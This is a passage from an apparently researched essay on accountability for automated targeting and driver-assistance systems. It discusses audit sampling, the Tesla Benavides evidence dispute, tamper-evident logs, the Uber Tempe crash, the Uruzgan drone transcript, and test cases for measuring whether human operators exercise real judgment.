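| 300 | 20% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 10% |

At 1,000 targets a day, a bound of 5% allows for up to 50 wrong ones. The last row is no better than the first, although the auditors have done a hundred times as much work. Nobody knows *d* for a real targeting programme, and a force can't estimate it from its own clean audits. The force would need a second source of truth, such as site visits or test cases with known answers.

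The cases may not be independent either. Three hundred approvals might come from ten officers who handled 30 each. If each officer either always checks or never does, the audit has effectively sampled ten people, and the bound is about 26%. A fault in their shared software would reduce the effective sample further.

The manual check of Lavender that Israeli officers described shows why a large enough sample doesn't guarantee an accurate error rate. If the check covered 300 randomly chosen names, the sampling error on the reported 10% error rate would be only about three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how the checkers knew who was a militant. If they used the same surveillance data as the software, they could have missed many of its mistakes.

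### Exercises, simulators and delayed upload

Supporters of logging can reply that a system doesn't need a live link during battle, because it can store its data and upload them when it returns to base. This works well for equipment that comes back, as the gunship did. But the email that reached its crew a day late shows that delayed data can arrive too late for the people making the decision, even if an investigator can still use them. Delayed upload also can't recover data from equipment that the enemy destroys, or data that an eye tracker never captured because it had no clear view of the eyes.

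Exercises and simulators can supply ground truth. Instructors know which vehicles are decoys because they placed them, and they can run the same scene hundreds of times, with and without a bus full of civilians. How well the results apply to combat depends on what the force is measuring.

Physical limits should carry over well from tests to combat. If a tracker loses the eyes of every soldier in a gas mask on a vibrating platform, it will hardly do better under fire. Faults in the machine should carry over too, since the Patriot had misclassified aircraft in tests before the war.

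Results about people are less likely to carry over to combat. The Special Forces in Kunduz had been fighting for almost four days with little rest, which few exercises reproduce. Participants also know that an exercise will contain something to find, so they look harder than they might in the third uneventful week of a deployment. Alternatively, they may take the exercise less seriously, like the two Volvo drivers who said they had decided not to intervene. A real enemy will also try tricks that the instructors have not thought of. Three thousand simulator runs without a failure would indicate a failure rate below about 0.1% in the simulator, but they would set no upper limit on the rate in combat.

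A force could check its simulator's predictions against the few real engagements with good evidence. With only 30 of these, it would detect a large difference but miss a small one. If the simulator predicted one failure in 1,000 and auditors found three in 30, the force would know its simulator was badly wrong. If they found none, the real rate could still be many times higher than the prediction.

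## Who would hold the record, and who would be blamed by it?

Data that survive a crash or a battle often end up with an organisation that has a stake in what they show. Carmakers usually hold the fullest records of crashes in which their own software was steering. Investigators have to ask the company for those records, and if it says it has none, they may have no way to check.

### The file Tesla said it had never received

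On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph, rammed a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and hit the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla (*Benavides v. Tesla*).

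After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally compresses the relevant data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn the snapshot into an augmented video that marks what the car detected and planned to do. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes how the plaintiffs began asking in May 2023 for the snapshot from the crash in their case. Tesla searched its index for the two identifiers that should have led to the file, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent it.

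The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The court concluded that Tesla had possessed the snapshot all along.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the data was nearly lost. Tesla's servers automatically confirmed to the car that they had received the data, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. According to testimony from a manager on the Autopilot team, someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy on the company's central database too. A hacker known online as greentheonly, working for the plaintiffs, found the car's copy and the confirmation within minutes of opening a duplicate of the computer's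 memory.

A police investigator had held the same computer five years earlier. About two months after the crash, he took it to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied some data from another part of the car onto the officer's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on was risky because it could start an automatic update and overwrite the file.

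Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said the data helped Tesla's case. In a different Florida lawsuit, a judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders to hand over evidence, according to his order of 23 October 2025, quoted in CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of test documents four days before the hearing.

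Whether Tesla acted in bad faith matters a great deal to a court, but much less to someone deciding who should hold the records, because an outsider who is told "we have no such file" can't tell a faulty index from a deliberate deletion. The plaintiffs learned about the file only because the police had a second copy and the car had stored a receipt.

The recovered video did not settle who was at fault. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. The car's planned path ran through the Tahoe. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both could be right, since an attentive driver could have seen the signs and reflectors marking the end of the road.

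On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). The jury assigned the other 67% of the blame to McGee. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that $200 million of the award is punitive and that Florida law does not allow punitive damages when a company has met industry standards and someone else was mainly at fault. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending in its latest update, dated 9 July 2026, so the verdict may not stand.

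### What the public cannot see

American carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to redact confidential business information. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla had redacted its account of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the system was designed for that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their accounts. Electrek is a persistent critic of Tesla, but anyone can check these counts against the published files.

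The city, month, car model, time and a speed before the crash remain visible, and Electrek's reporters use them to match reports to local news stories. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. In one, on 30 September in Naples, Florida, a Model X left the road, hit a traffic-light pole and rolled over, killing a passenger. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* says Tesla told the regulator that it had video, telematics and data from the car's event recorder. The public can read that the system was on and the car was doing 39 mph, but not what the car did or whether it had warned the driver.

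Another report concerns a Model 3 that hit an overturned lorry on Interstate 75 in May, killing three people. Redactions hide whether the driver was using Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* adds that the report was among the September filings, and that Electrek has now counted 4,669 Tesla reports, 69 of them marked fatal. NHTSA had already opened an audit of late filings. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) mentions reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes they described.

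American courts have mostly accepted the secrecy. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises a ruling that let NHTSA withhold Tesla records. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) describes a case brought by The Washington Post. The judge agreed that publishing the crash accounts and software versions would harm Tesla's competitive position, but was not persuaded that publishing the road conditions field would. In Europe, Popa's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator's file on its approval of Tesla's system is also sealed.

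Redaction is less serious than a missing file, because the regulator can still read the redacted text. But the public has to trust the regulator to notice a pattern and act on it.

### Making a log hard to alter

A log held only by an interested party is weak evidence in that party's favour. It is better evidence against the party, which is unlikely to have invented entries that hurt its own case. A favourable log is convincing only if someone else can read it and tell whether anyone has changed it.

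Engineers have a standard method for the second part. A hash function turns any file into a short string of digits, a kind of fingerprint, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. Each entry in a log can carry a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

*fingerprint of entry n = hash (entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

If somebody deletes or edits entry 40, the fingerprints from entry 40 onward no longer match. The holder could recalculate all of them to hide the change, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest one. That fingerprint takes only 32 bytes in a common version of the method and does not reveal what the log contains, so a company or an army could deposit a new one with an outsider every hour.

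This protects entries only after the system has written them. It does not help if a camera recorded the wrong thing or someone switched off a sensor, and a holder can still destroy the whole log. The outsider would then know that a log had existed, which the Benavides plaintiffs had to hire a hacker to establish. Such recoveries may not remain possible. The hacker, greentheonly, told The Washington Post that Tesla has tightened access so much that he could not extract the same data from a new crash.

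### A camera that nobody checked

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark, wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong, and a camera inside the car filmed her.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a designated crossing. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber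 had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

The video shows Vasquez repeatedly looking down towards the centre of the car. Police counted more than 200 such glances on the final stretch of the journey, including one that lasted most of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been watching the system's display, which was part of her job and was in roughly the same direction. Hulu's streaming records showed that the talent show *The Voice* had been playing on her phone until about the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had been reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that her own phone had distracted her. The camera showed that her eyes were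 off the road, but investigators needed other records to work out what she was looking at.

Uber could have watched footage of earlier drives at any time, but the NTSB found that it rarely checked whether operators were following its rules. A few months before the crash, it had removed the second employee from each car, leaving one person to watch both the road and the system. If supervisors had reviewed even a few drives a week, they might have noticed operators looking at their phones. After the crash, the stored video was useful mainly for establishing what Vasquez had done wrong.

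The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed. It also criticised Arizona's lax supervision of testing. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

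### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can play a similar role by absorbing the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

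One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. Early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation, although the panel had misled them.

Elish doesn't claim that people in this position are always innocent. Vasquez did look away from the road. But the company had given her a dull task that people perform badly, taken away her colleague and ignored its own footage, and prosecutors charged only her. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a 2016 Tesla promotional film came close to describing the role openly when it told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

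Records can also work in the driver's favour. In EA22-002, NHTSA treated drivers' inattention as evidence against the design of Autopilot, and Tesla issued a recall. NHTSA has since upgraded an inquiry into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. It learned of seven of the nine crashes behind that inquiry from mandatory reports or the press. The regulator has not yet found a defect, but the reports led it to examine the software as well as the drivers.

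The Benavides case falls in between. Before the trial, the judge ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The jury still gave him two thirds of the blame.

The outcomes differ partly because the people reading the records had different jobs. A prosecutor examines one death and must decide whether a particular person committed a crime. A safety regulator can compare hundreds of crashes, and if many drivers fail in the same way, the design is a more plausible explanation than the drivers' characters. The contents of the record also matter. NHTSA knew when hazards had come into view, and the Benavides jury saw what the car had detected. If a log contains only the operator's gaze and responses, a reader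 can find fault only with the operator.

### Secrecy and command in an armed force

No published study seems to have tested these lessons on weapon operators, so applying them here is an inference. The custody problem is probably worse in an armed force, because the organisation that carried out the attack also holds the data, controls access to the site and often runs the investigation.

An armed force has a better reason for secrecy than a carmaker, since its logs could help an enemy. But the force also decides what would help an enemy, and it may be tempted to withhold embarrassing records on the same grounds. Executive Order 13526, the American classification order of 2009, forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly check whether officials have obeyed without seeing the files.

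Commanders can also influence an investigation without touching the data. They may choose the investigator, define his questions and later write his performance review. American military law forbids commanders to interfere with courts-martial, but much of the important work happens before anyone considers a trial. After the Kunduz attack, the American commander in Afghanistan appointed generals from outside his command to investigate. They criticised people at several levels, and 16, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures but no criminal charges. This is a partial counter-example to Elish, since a good record led the investigators to blame people well beyond the crew who fired. MSF still wanted an independent inquiry, because the organisation under investigation had chosen the investigators.

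An operator suspected of a crime can usually refuse to answer questions, but a log has already recorded what he did. Using the log against him is probably lawful in many countries. American courts distinguish testimony from physical evidence such as blood, and the European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* in 1996. Gaze data would probably count as physical evidence. A written reason for each strike is harder to classify, because it expresses the officer's own thoughts. If he expects a prosecutor to read it, he will be tempted to write what a lawyer would want and leave out the doubts that an investigator most needs to see.

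Military aviation offers a way to reduce this problem. After an aircraft accident, the American armed forces can hold a safety investigation separately from the legal one. Safety investigators may promise witnesses confidentiality so that they will admit mistakes, while both teams can use factual data such as flight recordings. An armed force could likewise treat operators' logs as factual data and protect what operators say about them afterwards.

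### What a commander should have known

States already have to investigate suspected violations of humanitarian law, a duty that the Geneva text repeated. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, connects this duty to the control of autonomous weapons. He argues that "meaningful human control" should mean whatever control a responsible commander needs. The commander must understand what the weapon can do and explain this to her forces, limit at least where and when it operates, and be able to investigate why it did something unexpected, which she could hardly do without records.

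Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander may be criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, report or punish them. Miller stresses that the commander must also seek out reasonably available information, and cannot rely on assurances she should have known were unreliable.

Logs could therefore change what a commander "should have known". Suppose her unit's files contain hundreds of approvals made at exactly 31 seconds, all with the same typed reason. If she never opens them, she is in much the same position as Uber with its unwatched video, and a court might decide that the information was available to her. This gives a cautious commander a reason to keep fewer logs or delete them early, so someone above her should set the rules for keeping and reviewing them.

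The doctrine applies only to subordinates' crimes, and an officer who honestly mistakes a bakery for an ammunition store has usually not committed one. A log that showed careless review in such a case would matter more for discipline, training and software design than for a criminal trial.

### Unit, inspector general, prosecutor or outsider

The best argument for leaving logs with the unit is speed, since its officers know the context and can correct a dangerous habit the same day. But the logs might also incriminate those officers. According to British press reports, military police investigating killings by special forces in Afghanistan went to copy a headquarters server and learned that someone had permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from it.

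An inspector general works outside the unit's chain of command and usually has clearance to read secret files, so he can look for patterns without having to accuse anyone. In 2020, an inquiry by Australia's inspector-general reported credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The inquiry could compel soldiers to answer incriminating questions, but prosecutors could not use the answers against them. But an inspector general still depends on the government he inspects. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

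Military prosecutors know how to preserve evidence for a court and can act on what they find. Their involvement would show operators that the log has consequences, but it would also give operators the strongest reason to game the log. Because prosecutors look for individual guilt, a moral crumple zone would be more likely, and a confusing screen that misled 50 officers would be unlikely to become a criminal case.

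An outside body would have the most credibility with victims and with other states. The NTSB has no power to punish, but it can publish findings that embarrass a company and its regulators. States are much less willing to let outsiders investigate their wars. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, offered to investigate the Kunduz attack after MSF asked it to. It needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it.

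An armed force could divide responsibility for the log. The unit would keep the full log for daily use, and a copy would go to an inspector general, whose office would review a random sample. If the force approved 1,000 targets a day and the office checked 5% of them at ten minutes each, the review would take a little over eight hours, roughly one person's shift. A prosecutor would get access only when there was reason to suspect a crime. The outside body would hold only the fingerprints, which would let it detect a missing or altered log without reading any secrets. It could then say publicly that a log was missing, but it could not make the armed force produce it.

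## What would be better evidence of judgment than attention?

An inspector can learn little about an operator's judgment from a log that contains only gaze, clicks and times, even if the log is complete and unaltered. The inspector would learn more from a record of what information the operator had, how the operator interpreted it and who disagreed. One such record exists from a strike in Afghanistan, although nobody made it for that purpose.

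### What the Uruzgan crew said

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team was waiting for daylight near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. A Predator drone was following two SUVs, and later a pickup truck, which the team suspected of carrying Taliban fighters. The drone's crew, at an air base in Nevada, spoke by radio to the team's air controller. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed messages to the crew. After several hours, a helicopter crew fired on the vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

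Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the official transcript of the radio traffic and cockpit conversation. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay on the strike, quotes it alongside the screeners' messages, so a reader can compare what the crew received with what the pilot passed on:

| Time | Screeners' message to the crew | Pilot's message to the air controller |
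|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | A "possible rifle" |
| 05:36–05:38 | One child, then two, near an SUV | "Two possible children" |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helped a child into an SUV | "Potential use of human shields" |

The last two messages may not describe the same event. But the pilot added the word "possible" to the screeners' report of children, just after asking why they were so quick to report children and not a rifle. When the screeners wrote that a child was helping to load an SUV, the pilot replied, "that means he's guilty". The sensor operator, who aimed the camera, doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. He took the passengers' stop for the dawn prayer as a sign that they were Taliban, and he answered "teenagers can fight" when the screeners reported an adolescent.

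Harper's Magazine (2017) printed an extract in which the crew's coordinator hopes for a share of the attack: "Maybe headquarters will let us have one vehicle". The extract's wording differs slightly from the essay's in places, which is a good reason to keep the audio as well as a transcript.

Eye-tracking data would probably have shown nothing wrong with this crew, who watched the vehicles closely for hours. The transcript shows that they demanded more proof of innocence than of danger. The screeners seem to have been right about the children. Stars and Stripes reported that, according to the investigation's summary, two children were among the vehicles before the strike. Three of the wounded were children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

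The transcript also helps correct a later account. It shows that the pilot mentioned "possible children" to the air controller, whereas CNA (2018), a study of human control by a non-profit American research organisation, says the ground forces did not know that the analysts had reported children. It would be more accurate to say that the ground forces received a weaker version of the report.

However, the ground force commander, not the crew, decided to attack, and nobody recorded his reasoning at the time. He later told investigators he had discounted the idea that a senior Taliban figure was in the convoy, but his own air controller said the commander had still believed it. The essay concludes that nobody can now tell which of them was right.

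### What to store with each approval

Suppose an armed force wanted a better record for the officer who approved the strike on the suspected ammunition store. No force seems to have published such a form, so its contents here are an inference from the failures in cars and in past strikes. Software could fill in half of it without asking him anything:

| Entry | What it proves | How it could become a formality |
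|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen, and when | What he could have known when he approved | The software flashes up every document for a second so that none is missing from the file |
| System version and confidence score | Which software made the recommendation, and how strongly | The version number matches no model that anyone tested |
| Evidence he opened | That he went beyond the recommendation | He opens the same two files every time |
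| Time available, and who set the limit | Whether a full review was possible | "Urgent" becomes the default setting |

The entry for the screen should include the source of each statement, because people change the wording as they pass it on. In Uruzgan, the ground commander asked for an "AirTIC", a precaution that brings aircraft closer in case of a fight. The helicopter base logged the request as a "TIC", which means that troops are already in contact with the enemy, and the crews took off in a hurry. An investigator who saw only the base's log entry would understand why the crews hurried, but would not know that the base had recorded the request incorrectly.

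A version number is useful only if an investigator can trace it to a particular model. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) found that the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, does not clearly require a record linking each release to its training data, model, software build and settings. Without one, they warn, a team may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from corrupted data, a compromised model or a flaw in the code. Similarly, a confidence score of 90% means little unless the file also shows how often recommendations with that score were right in tests.

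The other four entries are closer to judgment, but the officer or his unit has to supply them.

The most useful evidence is probably the operator's own assessment, recorded before he sees the software's recommendation. The software could show him the images and reports and ask what the building is and who is inside. If he writes "bakery, people queuing" and then approves it as an ammunition store four seconds after the software's label appears, he will need to explain the change. If he writes "depot, guards, no civilians seen", that is evidence that he reached the view himself. Holbrook and colleagues needed each person's initial answer to measure how often people deferred to their robot. Answering first may also improve the decision. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the software made them think first, for example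 by having them decide before they saw the advice. However, people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

This entry could become a formality because the building's presence in the queue already suggests that the software flagged it. An officer who knows this can write "probably military" every time. To discourage this, the force could mix in buildings that the software has not flagged, as long as officers cannot approve an attack from the assessment screen.

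An officer's stated reason shows what he was prepared to defend, at least until officers start repeating a stock sentence. It might be better to ask him what would make him reject the target, because an investigator can then check whether he looked for it. These answers also become routine if everyone learns to name a fact that is never present.

The file should record doubts in the doubter's own words, with the reply and the name of the person who replied. These entries prove that someone raised an objection before the attack and show whether anyone dealt with it. In Uruzgan, the objections came from people whom the investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, had not expected to matter. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that he was surprised to find a civilian contractor in a central role, overseeing the other video analysts. A mandatory box for doubts would soon fill with remarks like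 "image quality moderate", and an empty box may only mean that officers have learned not to object.

Authority to refuse is the hardest entry to verify from a single file. A working reject button shows only that the software would have accepted a refusal. Gaube and colleagues count willingness to act as part of an overseer's capability, along with permission and skill, and a list of permissions can't show willingness. The unit's history is better evidence, and it should include how often officers refused, how often a commander overruled them and whether those who refused kept their posts. A policy that any officer may refuse is a formality if nobody has refused in a thousand approvals and some of the recommendations were bad.

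Even a fully completed form does little to guarantee good judgment. The Los Angeles Times reported that command posts in Afghanistan were supposed to complete long checklists before authorising an attack, but in Uruzgan they failed to analyse the situation properly.

### Test cases with known answers

A record of one decision does not show whether the officer can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Airports have a similar problem with bag screeners. Bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and her employer therefore can't judge her by how many she finds.

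Many airports use threat image projection, which places a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb in the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. A message then tells her that the picture was a test, or that she missed one, and the software stores the result. These pictures are seeded cases, meaning test cases with known answers placed among ordinary ones.

Seeding can itself change how people search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Frequent test pictures may therefore keep screeners alert, but they also make screeners look better at finding very rare items than they are. Screeners can also learn to recognise the pictures if the library is small. Seeding covers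 only the X-ray screen. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests.

To score an operator on seeded cases, an analyst needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of bad recommendations he rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones he rejects. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of sensitivity called d′, or "d-prime":

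*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. An operator who rejects good and bad recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are bad. Operator A rejects 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Operator B rejects 17% of all recommendations, chosen at random.

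| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected, out of 100 | 80 | 17 |
| Good recommendations rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 153 |
| Total rejected | 170 (17%) | 170 (17%) |
| Bad recommendations approved | 20 | 83 |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.1 | 0 |

A commander who saw only the rejection rate would think they were equally careful, although B approves four times as many bad targets. She might even cite the 17% as proof that neither is rubber-stamping.

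Operators with different rejection rates can also be equally good at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If A became more cautious without becoming more perceptive, he might reject 95% of the bad recommendations and 32% of the good ones. His d′ would still be about 2.1, but his overall rejection rate would rise to 38%. He would reject 15 more bad recommendations and nearly 200 more good ones. d′ can't show whether that exchange is sensible, because that depends on what the targets are.

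Small samples are a problem here too. An operator who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors could have a true hit rate from about 56% to 94%. A test also needs questions with known right answers. An examiner can check whether an operator notices that the software has labelled a bakery as a depot, but experienced lawyers may disagree about whether destroying a radar justifies a strike expected to kill four civilians.

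### False targets in a live system

An airport screener who misses a test picture of a bomb does no harm, because there is no bomb in the bag. But an officer who fails a test in a live targeting system has approved an attack, and if the software that should intercept the approval breaks down, a weapon may strike whatever is at the test target's coordinates.

Test material sometimes ends up outside the test. In January 2010 Slovak police hid plastic explosive in an unsuspecting passenger's luggage to test airport security, failed to retrieve it, and let him fly to Dublin with it. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live screens of the North American air defence command. Fighters took off before officers had checked the satellites and radars and confirmed that no missiles were coming.

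Live seeding could also do damage even when the interception works. Analysts might copy a false target into an intelligence file, where someone later finds it and believes it. Officers who know that some targets are false may approve a doubtful one, assuming that it is a test and the system will stop it. In missile defence, an operator who mistakes a real missile for a test may let it through, which could be fatal.

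### Exercises, replay and a second reader

Exercises avoid this danger because the weapons can't fire. They are well suited to testing how a whole team works, for example whether an analyst's doubt reaches the person who decides, but participants watch for tricks.

A force can get closer to ordinary work by using replay. An officer reviews old cases on a console not connected to a weapon, after someone has changed the recommendation or a fact. One officer might see the suspected depot as it was, another the same depot with a queue of people at the door, and a third the original images with the label "school". If all three approve, the facts on the screen probably have little influence on them. Replay tests what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, because it shows how the answer changes when the relevant facts change.

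Replaying old cases can even help test judgments of proportionality. An examiner can notice that a group of officers approves the same attack as readily with 40 expected civilian deaths as with four, without knowing how many deaths would be excessive. But the replays repeat the errors in the original intelligence, and officers may remember the cases and know that nobody will die. The altered images must also look real, or officers will learn to spot the editing.

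In a blind second review, another officer assesses the same live evidence without knowing what the first one decided. The review uses real cases and can stop a mistaken attack if both officers finish before the strike. The screeners in Florida gave something like a second review of the Uruzgan video, but their reports reached the ground team only through the drone crew, who disagreed with them. A second reviewer therefore needs a way to report to the person who decides without going through the first reviewer.

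Two readers can agree often even if neither is exercising judgment. Two operators like B, who reject 17% of cases at random, would agree on 72% of cases because both approve most of what they see. Two like A would agree on 81% if their mistakes were independent. The difference between the pairs is larger if the commander looks only at cases that the first reader rejected. The second reader would reject 17% of those if both were like B, and 43% if both were like A. Neither measure would reveal an error that both readers shared, such as trusting the same bad informant.

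### Would it be better to regulate outcomes?

CNA would object that all of this focuses on the wrong thing. In its study, it argues that the Geneva talks should stop focusing on process, including human control, and aim to reduce "inadvertent engagements", or attacks that hit civilians or friendly forces by mistake.

The study offers strong evidence against relying on human judgment. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers watched a group on a nearby ridge and thought they saw a weapon on someone's back. The group was girls cutting grass with sickles, who had taken off their headscarves to carry it. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others. The soldiers were paying attention and a commander approved the attack, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented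 it.

According to CNA, making some of the judgments earlier did help. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning, before an operation, what normal civilian activity looked like. It also considered alternatives such as placing snipers in advance so that troops would need bombs less. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission.

CNA also cites a finding that self-driving cars were five times as likely as conventional ones to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules but did not anticipate bad driving by humans. CNA argues by analogy that a weapon that follows the law is not necessarily safe enough, and that states should compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. If autonomous weapons do so less often, the law might require their use.

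Victims care about the outcome, so this is a serious argument. But states would have to measure mistaken attacks reliably, which is harder than counting crashes. Suppose two weapons each hit the wrong target in 40 of 1,000 strikes. Patrols reach the sites of the first weapon's strikes and recognise half of its mistakes. The second weapon is used far behind enemy lines, where assessors recognise one mistake in ten. The official error rates would be 2% and 0.4%, and the second weapon would seem five times as safe.

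Even the car comparison was less certain than CNA suggests. Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak, who made it in 2015, warned that the margins of error overlapped and that the self-driving cars might actually have had the lower crash rate.

Outcomes are also a poor guide to one officer's judgment. A force needs outcome data to find out how often its attacks go wrong, but it also needs decision records to find out why. CNA reports that drone strikes in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of strikes by manned aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. Analysts attributed part of this difference to a complicated command structure and poor exchange of information. Records of who told whom what would help them test such an explanation.

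### Two frameworks from 2026

Gaube and colleagues combine the two approaches. They define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, but judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. For monitoring to work, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and a suitable action must be available. Of these five conditions, a gaze log mainly provides evidence of noticing, and that evidence is indirect.

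An organisation uses their template to describe who oversees a system, what authority those people have, how they decide and how they record their reasons for audit. It covers people who check individual outputs, people who look for patterns over weeks and people who enforce the rules. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on weapons. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. They admit that there is no settled way to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, because the criteria are hard to measure. A completed template would therefore show that an organisation had planned its oversight, but not that an officer had exercised judgment on a given occasion.

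American defence buyers may not have to write even that much. Lugo and Davis traced an imaginary program, whose software would combine imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway. They found explicit guidance on testing, but only partial guidance on human oversight, data, traceability and maintenance. The Pentagon has published extensive principles on responsible AI, yet the pathway "does not mandate an Oversight Plan" or a specific review to check that the principles have been applied. A program could reach the field without documented limits on use or a technical way for a person to override the software.

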